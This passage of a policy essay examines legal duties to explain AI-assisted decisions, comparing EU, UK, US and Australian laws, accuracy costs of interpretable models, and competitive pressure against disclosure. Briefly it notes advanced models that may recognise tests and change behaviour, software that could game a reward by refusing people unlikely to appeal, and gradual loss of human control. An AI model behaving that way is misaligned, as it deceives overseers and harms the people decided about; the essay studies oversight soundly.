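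Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now fully automate most decisions if they inform the people affected and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI, but these recommendations create no duties by themselves.

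The committee also objects that large AI developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to identify risks. The same problem could weaken Article 86, because it requires the organisation using a system to give the explanation. A small employer might have to explain a hiring tool whose workings only the supplier knows. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice placed the duty on the company that produced the score, which is a better model for systems that organisations buy.

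### The laws side by side

| Instrument | Who gets reasons | What triggers the duty | Who checks | What they can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (since 2018) | The person affected | A fully automated decision with serious effects, or a score that a lender draws strongly on | Data protection authorities and courts | The decision and the practice behind it |
| Consumer Credit Directive (since 20 November 2026) | A consumer who asks | Automated processing in a credit check | The lender, then national authorities and courts | The credit decision |
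| AI Act, Article 86 (since 2 August 2026, but of uncertain use before December 2027) | The person affected | A serious decision based on an Annex III system | National authorities and courts | Article 86 itself gives no right to a new decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | People learn that AI is involved, and the regulator receives the impact assessment | Supply or use of a high-risk system | The organisation's overseers, then national authorities | One output, or the whole system |
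| AI Act, Article 75a (since 2026) | The AI Office | An order from the Office | The Office and its auditors | The system, if it breaks the Act |
| California's rules (from 1 January 2027) | The person affected, on request | Software that largely replaces human judgment in a significant decision | The state privacy agency and attorney general | The decision, on appeal to a human, and unlawful practices |
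| Colorado's amended law, as it applies to banks (from 1 January 2027) | A refused customer | A refusal that used AI | The customer, who looks for errors | Wrong data |
| Australia's disclosure duty (from 10 December 2026) | Anyone who reads the privacy policy | A program that makes or substantially helps to make significant decisions | The Information Commissioner | Mainly the privacy policy |
| Britain's 2025 Act | The person affected | A fully automated significant decision | The data protection regulator and courts | The decision and unlawful practices |

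### How the laws measure up to the six conditions

These laws are weakest in what they cover, because most of the duties begin only when an organisation makes a decision about an identifiable person. If the disability agency raised its pass mark from 50 to 55, nobody could demand reasons for the new mark itself, and an applicant it later refused could ask only about her own case. Article 27 comes closest to covering the choice of pass mark, because the agency would have to assess the system's risks to people's rights before using it. But the agency would not have to defend the pass mark or describe the alternatives it rejected. The AI Act also leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The security service that Kulveit and colleagues imagine, with its power to prevent unrest, would therefore owe nobody an explanation under the Act.

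Explanations also don't have to include much. An organisation generally has to describe its logic or the main elements of its decision, but it doesn't have to justify the rule it applied. Günther and colleagues suggest that their explanation cards could help companies meet some of the AI Act's duties, but a card would not include a justification for a bank's rule either.

The GDPR is the strongest of these laws on faithfulness because of the Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied". None of them expressly requires an organisation to change the inputs to a decision and check whether its explanation still holds. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for detecting drift. In the earlier example, the agency's cut-off fell from six hours to four over three years. An auditor who arrived at the end might find that the agency had lawfully deleted the first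 two and a half years of logs.

Scrutiny depends on people knowing their rights and on regulators having time to enforce them. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority found in 2026 that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. The authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of its cases from 2018 to 2023, according to European statistics. The AI Act also relies on overseers inside each organisation, but experiments give little reason to expect them to catch most errors.

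The laws do better on the power to redirect. Data protection authorities can ban a practice as well as impose fines, and authorities under the AI Act can have a system withdrawn from the market. In the Robodebt case, by contrast, the ombudsman could only make recommendations. The laws' durability is more doubtful, since lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties and Colorado's law before either took effect.

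### Do these laws protect against gradual disempowerment?

An insurer could comply with all of these laws while people lost control of it. Suppose it introduces 20 AI systems over five years, and each replaces 100 employees. It assesses every system the law covers, appoints an overseer for each and explains every refused claim. By the end, 2,000 people who understood the business have left, and the insurer has never had to check whether it could operate without the AI systems.

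The insurer might also let AI choose which products to sell, which regions to leave and how to invest its money. These choices could affect a whole region more than any refused claim, but they are not decisions about one person, so these laws give nobody a right to the reasons. The same is true when a minister asks an AI system which tax law to propose. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is largely about choices like these, and about how small handovers of decisions to AI add up.

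Defenders of individual rights can reply that small cases have repeatedly changed whole systems. The SCHUFA ruling came from a case brought by one woman who had been refused a loan. Since then, PPC Land reports, Austria's data protection authority has found certain automated credit scoring unlawful under Article 22, and a German court has ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. A complaint by 171 French drivers led to the latest Uber fine and two earlier ones. The three fines total about €1.125 billion, but Uber is contesting all of them and may pay much less.

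These cases also make regulators more capable. During the Uber case, the Dutch authority consulted on what counts as meaningful human intervention and what an explanation should contain. Its staff have learned how to obtain a company's records, test its claims about human review and co-operate with foreign regulators. A legislature that wanted to examine how far banks or ministries depend on AI would need people with this experience.

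But individual complaints alert regulators only to practices that harm people enough for someone to object. Regulators who rely on them can miss cases where AI has taken over without upsetting anyone, and a handover that customers like could still leave nobody able to redirect the institution.

A comparison of existing regimes suggests what to add. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six tests from political theory. The arrangements included sentencing software in American courts, the regulation of medical AI by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU AI Act and leading AI companies' voluntary commitments.

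The tests most consistently under strain were whether an arrangement justifies its decisions in terms that the people affected could accept, and whether those people can effectively challenge decisions. The ability to correct or stop a system was under less strain. For sentencing software, for example, Rost rated justification and the ability to challenge as strained but correction as adequate, because courts had restricted the software and several places had changed it or stopped using it. The FDA received a "strong" rating for accountability. It reviews devices before companies can sell them, collects reports of problems afterwards and can order recalls.

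These ratings deserve caution because Rost made all 36 alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses. The arrangements for the most capable AI were also among the weakest institutions in the sample, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of badly designed oversight. Still, the comparison is a reason not to rely on explanations alone. Rost expects disclosure to help much less with advanced models than with simple sentencing software, because advanced models can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

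Existing law therefore does not directly protect against gradual disempowerment, but legislators could extend it. Article 27 already requires many organisations to write an assessment before they use a high-risk system. Legislators could require that assessment to justify the system's main settings, state how many human decisions it will replace and describe how the organisation would work without it. Each year, the regulator could add up the answers for each sector and report the totals to parliament. For the insurer, the assessments would have to cover all 20 systems, including those that affect no individual customer, because only the total would show that 2,000 people had left.

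## Weighing the cost in worse decisions

Suppose a hospital's AI system finds 50 dangerous heart blockages a year that no method its doctors can follow would catch, using patterns in the scans that nobody can describe. If the hospital may act only on reasons that people can assess, it cannot treat those 50 patients, and some of them will die. When nobody can explain the best available judgment, a duty to give reasons makes institutions use a worse one. People then suffer from avoidable errors, and the harm could grow as AI improves.

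*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives this objection some theoretical support. It argues that in complex settings an AI system cannot both perform well enough for practical use and have an explanation that is understandable and completely faithful to its behaviour. But a completely faithful explanation must describe everything the system does, in enough detail to distinguish it from any other system, whereas an applicant refused a disability benefit needs only the grounds for that refusal. The paper recommends explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Some good judgments may still have no grounds that people can assess, so the strength of the objection depends on how common these judgments are and how much accuracy an institution loses without them.

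### How large is the gap?

A duty to give reasons makes decisions worse only to the extent that the best system that gives assessable reasons performs worse than the best one that does not. The duty doesn't require a hospital to refuse to use AI, because a language model can set out the evidence for a diagnosis and a doctor can check it. AI systems now outperform doctors at some tasks, so a hospital that refused to use them would probably make more mistakes. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya et al., 2026) compared eight doctors with five AI systems on 150 simulated consultations in Polish. The doctors' first diagnosis was right in 57.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5's in 74.0%. Reviewers rated 26.3% of the doctors' treatment plans as poor or very poor, against 5.3% of Claude's. However, the cases were invented, and most of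 the researchers work for the company behind another of the systems, which scored 82.0%.

The difference in accuracy between readable and complex models can be very small. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less readable. When the data are meaningful facts in a table, such as age or income, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. The sentencing program COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet three rules about age and past crimes are just as accurate. Complexity also introduces errors. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

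Readability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret its models, it found problems in the data and false assumptions about the data. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

A recent test on health data supports Rudin. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who had had a heart attack above a random person who had not, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. They first removed two facts that mostly become known after heart disease is diagnosed,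 such as an earlier chest scan. An "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate score for each factor and for some pairs of factors, then reached 0.843, and the best opaque model 0.844. Removing the two facts lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly 50 times the gap between these two models.

The readable model also had a serious fault. It detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. The researchers could see that sex affected the score partly through its combinations with age, general health and smoking, and editing the model reduced the gap to about one percentage point. However, setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well on an opaque model. Readability helped explain the fault, but people could have found and repaired it by comparing results for men and women.

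#### Where readable models lose

The evidence for the objection is stronger in lending. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The best was TabPFN-3, a model trained on huge numbers of artificial tables that predicts using a bank's past loans as examples. It had an average AUC of 0.764 and classified 72.7% of borrowers correctly, against 0.715 and 66.7% for logistic regression, a simple formula that banks have long used.

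Six points would be a lot of accuracy to lose for readability, but the gap probably overstates the loss. Baesens and colleagues did not test an explainable boosting machine, which can capture patterns that logistic regression misses. They also chose each model's cut-off to suit a different measure of success. The gap in AUC shrank from 0.067 to 0.029 when they removed defaults until only one borrower in 400 defaulted. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 sets, so a bank would have to correct its estimates before using them to set aside money for losses.

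*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for predictions from tables, includes explainable boosting machines. The best one had an Elo rating of 1292, against 1569 for the best opaque model. That gap means the opaque model should win about 83% of comparisons, though it might win many of them by very little. Opaque models have since improved. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's maker, Prior Labs, ranks a version of the model first among 89 methods on the same benchmark. On a harder benchmark, older kinds of neural network still did best on very large tables and on cases from unfamiliar groups, such as a new hospital, or from periods later than the training data. Public agencies always decide later cases than the ones their software learned from, so they may gain less than the ranking suggests.

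Researchers are also making the new models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a modified model in which every prediction is a weighted average of past results. Across 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.2% of the original model's. A bank could use this to show a rejected loan applicant which past customers counted most towards the decision. But an opaque model still determines which customers resemble her, so she would not learn why the resemblance should matter.

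All of this evidence comes from tabular data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, notes that interpretability means something different for raw data such as images, where an explanation may itself have to be visual. The hospital's heart scans are therefore a harder case for the duty to give reasons than the bank's loans.

### What a slightly worse system can save

A less accurate system can make fewer errors in the long run if people find its faults sooner. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and can choose between two systems:

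- One gives reasons and normally errs in 6% of cases.
- The other is opaque and normally errs in 5%.

Each year brings a 10% chance of a hidden fault that adds five percentage points of error. The agency finds and fixes such a fault after half a year if it has reasons, and after four years if it does not. The expected number of errors for each year of operation is

1,000,000 × (*e* + *q* × *s* × *t*)

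where *e* is the normal error rate, *q* is the yearly chance of a fault, *s* is the error it adds and *t* is how many years it lasts. With reasons, the agency makes 60,000 ordinary errors and 2,500 from faults, or 62,500 in total. Without them, it makes 50,000 ordinary errors and 20,000 from faults, or 70,000. The duty therefore prevents 7,500 errors a year.

The two systems break even when the gap in normal accuracy is 1.75 points. If the gap is three points, the duty causes 12,500 extra errors a year. Other changes can reverse the result too:

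| Assumption that changes | Errors a year with reasons | Errors a year without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62,500 | 70,000 |
| The accuracy gap is three points | 82,500 | 70,000 |
| The yearly chance of a fault is 5% | 61,250 | 60,000 |
| Audits of results find the opaque system's faults within a year | 62,500 | 55,000 |
| The stated reasons are false, so faults last four years in both systems | 80,000 | 70,000 |

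How much sooner reasons get a fault fixed matters most, and is also the hardest number to estimate. With a one-point gap, they must get it fixed at least two years sooner to outweigh the worse decisions they cause. Reasons may save little time if the agency doesn't have to act on them, as with Robodebt.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Ordinary errors may be scattered among applicants, whereas a hidden fault can harm the same group year after year. A legislature might reasonably accept a few thousand more scattered errors to prevent that.

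### What irreversible loss of control would add

Every fault in this calculation eventually ends. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and after such a loss some faults might never end. Suppose one in ten faults in the opaque system lasted 30 years instead of four, because the agency could no longer work without the software. Each of these longer faults would cause another 1.3 million errors, adding an expected 13,000 errors per year of operation. The break-even gap would rise from 1.75 points to 3.05, so the duty would be barely worthwhile even with a three-point gap.

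Nobody knows whether one in ten is a realistic figure. The objector can reply that the deaths of the hospital's patients are irreversible too. And if a designer multiplies even a tiny chance of losing control by a large enough harm, the result will justify almost any number of avoidable deaths.

A better approach is to ask how much a particular use of AI adds to the danger. Opaque software that reads heart scans adds little danger if doctors still decide what to look for and can stop using it. The danger is greater if a ministry relies on opaque AI advice about which taxes to propose, because people could lose the ability to decide what counts as an error.

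### Judging systems by their results

If results are what matter, an institution could publish its results instead of its reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority provides a basis for this, and Rost considers it the most promising route to legitimacy for AI in government. On Raz's view, an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them. They do not have to understand how it reaches its directions, but they must be able to judge its record. Medicine often works like this. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials showed that it helps, although researchers still debate how it works.

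An agency could test its software in a similar way by assigning claims at random to the opaque system or the reasoned one. If independent examiners can tell which decisions were wrong, about 8,150 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 5% and 6%. Detecting a fault that doubled the error rate from 5% to 10% would take only about 430 claims from before the fault and 430 from after. These are small samples for an agency that makes a million decisions a year. Where correct answers become known quickly, as with weather forecasts, judging by results is probably better than demanding reasons. It might also suit geopolitical forecasting, where AI systems now match or sometimes outperform people, according to research cited in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026).

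This safeguard is weaker when the results of decisions take a long time to appear. In the example above, the opaque system makes fewer errors only if the agency fixes the system's faults within two and a half years. If it takes two years to learn whether a refused applicant could sustain regular work, auditors have six months left to notice a pattern and get it corrected.

A bank learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. It could find out by lending to some of them at random. Given the profits and losses of the plumber's bank, each loan with a 12% risk of default would lose €288 on average, so 1,000 experimental loans would cost €288,000. That may be a reasonable price for a bank, but a child-protection agency could not leave randomly chosen children in homes it considers dangerous.

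People may also disagree about which results are good, and a system can learn to improve its score without improving its decisions. If an agency rewards its software for having few refusals overturned, the software could refuse the people least likely to appeal. Rost points out that better measures may not solve this problem when a system is vastly more capable than its overseers, because the system might be the only one able to tell whether a measure still captures what they care about. Reasons cannot fully solve the problem either, but they at least show people which aims and trade-offs to question.

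### Designs between full reasons and none

The hospital can usually save its 50 patients and still give reasons. It can use the opaque system to decide whom to examine, then give those patients an angiogram, an X-ray that shows blocked heart arteries. Doctors would operate because of a blockage they can see. A tax authority can likewise let software choose whom to investigate but demand money only on evidence from the investigation. This design suits cases where an independent test is safe and affordable. If the hospital has to examine 500 people to find the 50, 450 will undergo an unnecessary procedure, so it should publish how often the system is wrong.

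#### Opaque advice, human reasons

Sometimes no such test exists, and a person has to decide after seeing the system's advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI system's answers and sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only eight of 23 if at least one did.

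These groups are small, and doctors who were already persuaded may have judged the sources more generously. Still, a person's written reasons may just repeat the AI's argument. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that a decision-maker needs some prior information to benefit from an explanation, because otherwise she has nothing to judge it by. Opaque advice therefore suits decisions where the person knows the field and has evidence from outside the system.

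#### Independent judgments

Berger and colleagues tested a way to keep people's judgments independent. A person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting people decide with AI advice. It also did better than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons.

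This arrangement helps with a duty to give reasons because at least one person has reached every final decision independently and can write down why. However, it did worse than AI advice when the AI was wrong. After a disagreement, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of cases, whereas people who received that answer as advice kept their own correct answer in 80%. An agency should therefore monitor how often its staff disagree with the system, since a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of applicants could reveal a fault.

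The design also needs many people. Berger and colleagues needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases. At those rates and 30 minutes per judgment, an agency with a million decisions a year would need roughly 380 to 470 full-time staff. That may be affordable for decisions about removing children or stopping someone's only income, but not for sorting routine claims.

#### Reasons for the choice of system

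An institution could justify using an opaque system for routine decisions without explaining each output. It would publish the system's aim, the errors the institution tolerates and the results of a trial against the best interpretable alternative. This suits decisions that are frequent, individually minor and easy to check afterwards, such as whether to block a suspicious card payment. The customer will usually report a mistaken block, and the bank can reverse it within minutes.

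An institution that wants to use an opaque model should have to prove that a readable one would make its decisions too much worse. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at classification. An agency that has tried only one readable model therefore doesn't know how much accuracy it would lose by choosing readability. It should test several, estimate how much accuracy it could lose before readability stopped being worthwhile, and use the opaque model only if the measured loss is larger. Permission to use the opaque model should expire after a few years, because both kinds of model keep improving.

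The agency could also run the best readable model alongside the opaque one and investigate when they start to disagree more often. In the earlier example, if this let the agency fix faults within a year, it would make about 55,000 errors a year, fewer than with either system alone. Auditors would still have to check for faults that the two models share.

A benefits agency could let opaque software approve claims without giving individual reasons, but require every refusal to come with a reason that others can assess. Refusals need this safeguard more because a wrongful one can leave someone without an income, while a wrongful approval costs the public some money. Auditors would still need to compare approval rates between groups, because software that favours some applicants would change who receives the benefit without anyone noticing.

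None of these shortcuts suits decisions about an institution's aims, because no trial can settle what those aims should be. If nobody can justify an AI system's recommendation about those aims in terms people understand, the legislature should not adopt it, however accurate the system has been at other tasks.

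## Keeping the duty alive under competition

A duty to give reasons can work well for years and then disappear because the institutions that obey it cannot keep up with those that don't. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies with strict human oversight would probably fall behind companies that hand control to AI, perhaps until they could no longer compete. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, so investors will prefer firms that need few people. Governments widen the gap by taxing wages and regulating working conditions while placing few such burdens on AI. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. A bank might therefore run short of people who can judge a loan application before its software is good enough to replace them.

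The firms that win this race then gain influence over the rules. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that build AI already have a motive to oppose some regulation of it. A legislature may therefore have to defend the duty to give reasons against companies that grew rich by avoiding it.

### How quickly the duty could lose ground

Suppose two groups of firms start out equal in size. The first gives reasons and grows by 10% a year, and the second does not and grows by 15%. After *t* years, the first group's share of the total is

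1.1<sup>*t*</sup> / (1.1<sup>*t*</sup> + 1.15<sup>*t*</sup>)

which is 39% after ten years and 21% after thirty. The result depends heavily on how much growth the duty costs:

| Growth under the duty | Growth without it | Share under the duty after 10 years | After 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 15% | 39% | 21% |
| 12% | 15% | 43% | 31% |
| 14% | 15% | 48% | 43% |

Even in the first row, the firms that give reasons grow to 17 times their original size in thirty years. Their owners and customers might see nothing wrong, even though firms that explain nothing would by then control most of the economy.

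Nobody has measured the cost of the duty, so the five-point gap is only an illustration. The model is too pessimistic in assuming that the gap never closes and that opaque firms never suffer from their hidden mistakes. It also assumes, too optimistically, that the first group keeps its promise, when a bank that has lost a fifth of its market is likely to drop the duty, or lobby against it, long before thirty years have passed.

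### How large a penalty has to be

A law can close the gap by punishing firms that skip the duty. Suppose skipping it saves a firm €50 million a year, and the chance of a penalty is 5% a year. The expected penalty exceeds the saving only if

0.05 × penalty > €50 million

so the penalty must be more than €1 billion. The highest fine for breaching the AI Act's rules on human overseers is 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company, which reaches €1 billion only if turnover is above €33 billion. A company with a turnover of €5 billion would pay at most €150 million, so the regulator would have to catch it at least one year in three.

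Delay weakens the threat further. The Dutch fine against Uber came six years after its drivers complained. If a firm can earn 10% a year on the money while it waits, a fine that arrives six years late has to be about €1.8 billion to deter as much as an immediate fine of €1 billion. A firm worth €300 million also can't lose more than that, however large the fine.

More frequent inspection usually works better than larger fines. If inspectors test every large lender's explanations every second year and reliably spot false ones, the chance of a penalty rises to 50% and the necessary fine falls to just over €100 million. A licence works better still, because a firm that must show how it explains its decisions before it may trade cannot bet on escaping notice.

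### Disclosure duties that lasted and duties that eroded

Some expensive disclosure duties have survived decades of competition. Since 1934, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to publish regular reports, which cost money to prepare and can help competitors. But a company can't sell shares on an exchange without publishing them, and shareholders can sue over false statements. Investors also seem to value the information. In 1964 Congress extended the duty to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. The economists Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen estimated that shares in the companies most affected gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more than those of comparable companies between the law's proposal and when it took effect. But companies can still avoid the duty by staying private, and the number listed in the United States has roughly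 halved since the mid-1990s.

Drug companies have even less room to avoid their duty. Since 1938, an American company has had to submit evidence that a new medicine is safe, and since 1962, that it works. Trials can take years, but no competitor can win customers by skipping them, because it would not be allowed to sell the drug. But in 1994 Congress confirmed that companies could sell dietary supplements without first proving that they work. About 4,000 supplements were on sale then, and by 2019 the Food and Drug Administration estimated that there were more than 50,000.

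Under international rules dating from 1951, governments are supposed to investigate serious aviation accidents and publish what they find, so that others can prevent the next one. Airlines have good reason to support this, since they fly the same types of aircraft and a crash frightens everyone's passengers. But competition weakened the explanations that manufacturers give before an aircraft flies. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus, and had promised one airline $1 million off each 737 MAX if its pilots needed simulator training. It left a new flight-control program out of the pilots' manual, and that program contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft first, other countries followed, and American airlines could not fly it for 20 months.

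European rules on sustainability reporting eroded much sooner. They required companies to disclose their effects on the environment and society, but in February 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting about 80% of the companies covered, most of which had not yet published a first report.

| Duty | Who valued the information | What a company lost by skipping it | Where the duty gave way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
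| Listed companies' reports | Investors, who could also sue | Access to public stock markets | Companies stayed private |
| Evidence on medicines | Doctors and insurers | The right to sell the drug | Supplements fell outside it |
| Air accident reports | Airlines, manufacturers and passengers | Trust, and sometimes permission to fly | Boeing said too little before the crashes |
| Sustainability reports | Some investors and campaigners | Little at first | Lawmakers narrowed it early |

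Control of market access seems to have made the most difference. It protects honest companies from being undercut by rivals, and it works even when customers do not care about the information. Four examples cannot prove this, but they suggest a risk for AI. Few people choose a bank by how well it explains refusals, and banks have little reason to please borrowers they have turned down. Unless companies must give reasons to keep a licence, their reasons for AI decisions could end up like the sustainability reports.

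### Can reasons pay for themselves?

Boeing saved very little by leaving the program out of the manual, and the grounding cost it more than $20 billion. If opaque institutions regularly suffer losses like this, institutions that give reasons may be no worse off in the long run. In the growth model, the faster group's advantage disappears if a hidden fault destroys about 36% of its value once every ten years. A smaller loss would be enough if the duty slowed growth less.

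AI could reduce that cost. Caputo proposes reusable evaluations and AI tools for overseers. If these cut the "scrutability tax" from five percentage points of growth to one, the firms that give reasons would have 43% of the market after thirty years instead of 21%.

This argument supports having the duty, but not leaving it to the market. The person who chooses opaque software may not be there when it fails. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for five years has a 59% chance of leaving before the first one. Many errors also cost the institution nothing. The plumber's bank has a motive to find a fault that makes it refuse profitable borrowers, but not one that makes it demand pointless paperwork from people it would refuse anyway. Robodebt's errors brought in money for the Australian government for years.

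Liability can make the institution bear these costs. If a bank had to compensate everyone it refused on a false ground, checking its reasons would save it money. The need to keep customers' trust may also help, particularly when customers can compare suppliers before they commit. A hospital buying diagnostic software can reject a company that won't explain how it tested the product, whereas a benefits applicant can't apply to a different agency.

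### Why the EU delayed its AI duties

Lawmakers gave practical reasons for postponing the AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems. According to the European Union's amending regulation, standards and national authorities had arrived late, which made compliance harder than expected and threatened to raise costs sharply. There was truth in this. In Armangau (2025), *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, the head of a body representing the companies that check AI systems says that many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. But those states caused that delay themselves, and a government that dislikes a duty can weaken it by failing to prepare for it.

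Companies had also been asking for a delay because of competition. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). They argued that the rules endangered the ability of European industries to use AI "at the scale required by global competition" (The Star, 2025, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*). The American vice president, JD Vance, had attacked the EU's regulation as "excessive" that February.

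Germany and France called for a one-year pause, and Sweden and Czechia had wanted a delay for months. But Spain and the Netherlands objected that a delay would weaken the safeguards before they had a chance to work, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause on EU*. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission, backed by France and Germany, hoped its wider plan to simplify digital rules would save billions of euros. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described the plan, published in November, as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from Big Tech and make Europe more competitive.

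The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the plan with the industry's requests in *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026). They quote two technology trade associations that wanted the duties to wait until at least 12 months after standards or guidance appeared. Meta wanted a pause so that the EU would not fall behind in "the global AI race". By the groups' count, the digital industry's annual lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Several governments also wanted the delay, so the similarity between the requests and the proposals does not prove that lobbying caused it. The groups think insurers had more influence than technology companies on the separate proposal to relax the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

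The industry did not get everything. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission wanted the start date to depend on its own later decision that standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The Commission also proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, but the final law kept the registration requirement, with a shorter form. The law did weaken the duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. This matters because reviewers cannot make use of a reason if they don't know how the system can go wrong.

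Concessions have not ended the pressure. In June, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks welcomed the delay. A month later, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) described companies complaining that the EU was still simplifying its rules too slowly, although the Commission had proposed about a dozen packages of cuts since February 2025.

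Foreign competition justifies only part of this delay. The Act covers high-risk systems used in the EU wherever the supplier is based, so an American bank lending to consumers in Germany would have had the same duties as a German one. A benefits agency has no foreign competitors. The argument is more convincing for a manufacturer that must certify the AI in its machines but competes abroad with companies that don't have to. Lawmakers could have given exporters more time while applying the duties to lenders and public bodies on the original date, if they had also prepared the authorities.

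#### Making the duty harder to remove

A lawyer quoted by Armangau said the Commission's plan bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations. A duty to give reasons should require anyone who proposes to repeal, delay or narrow it to publish their grounds, the evidence on costs and the names of those who asked for the change.

Governments can also weaken a duty without repealing it, by cutting the budget of the people who enforce it. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that deal with long-term dangers, which only a supermajority could change. The same protection would suit the budgets of auditors who test stated reasons. The protected sum should be small, because the money would stay with the auditors even in a crisis when a hospital needed it more.

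### When states are the rivals

A regulator can bar a company from a market for failing to give reasons, but no regulator has similar power over states. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind those that give AI more power, especially where the first to act gains a lasting advantage. Each government may then drop the duty to give reasons because it expects others to do the same.

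Suppose two rival states each get benefits worth 10 a year if both keep the duty to give reasons, and 8 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that state gets 12 and the other gets 6. Each state does better by dropping the duty whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 8 instead of 10.

The prospect of retaliation can change this. Suppose each state would permanently abandon the duty once it noticed that the other had. A state that cheats gains 2 a year until its rival notices, and loses 2 a year from then on. If the rival needs *n* years to notice, and the state values next year at a fraction *d* of this year, cheating does not pay as long as

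*d*<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ ½

If a rival takes one year to detect a breach, the state has to value next year at least half as much as this one for the agreement to hold. That minimum rises to 79% if detection takes three years and 93% if it takes ten. Agreements between rivals therefore depend on how quickly each can detect a breach.

Breaches of this duty would be hard to detect. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a foreign government can't easily tell whether a defence ministry gives its own parliament honest reasons. Even an open breach may have no consequences. Three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in 2022, killing 132 people, China had still not published a final report, and no other country could make it publish one.

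AI companies face a similar problem of trust, since none of them can easily check how its rivals supervise the systems they use internally.

A state can nevertheless keep much of the duty without its rival's agreement, because giving reasons slows a decision only if the reasons must come first. A missile-defence system with 30 seconds to act can record what it detected and which rule it applied, and the armed forces can explain the action to a legislative committee within a month. The explanation cannot undo a mistaken launch, but it allows the committee to change the rule before the next one. Decisions about whether to buy such a system, or which targets it may attack without a person's approval, take months anyway, so few would become dangerously late if a minister had to justify them in a closed hearing.

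Secrecy can also weaken the state that chooses it. Soviet specialists learned in 1983 that inserting the control rods into the type of reactor used at Chernobyl could briefly increase its power, but the plant's operators did not get a proper warning. The effect contributed to the explosion there in 1986. A government that lets opaque AI manage its power grid or its army could likewise be unaware of weaknesses in them, though it may not believe this until something fails.

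### Which decisions would lose the duty first

The decisions below run from those most likely to keep the duty to those most likely to lose it.

| Decision | Pressure to drop the duty | What could last |
| --- | --- | --- |
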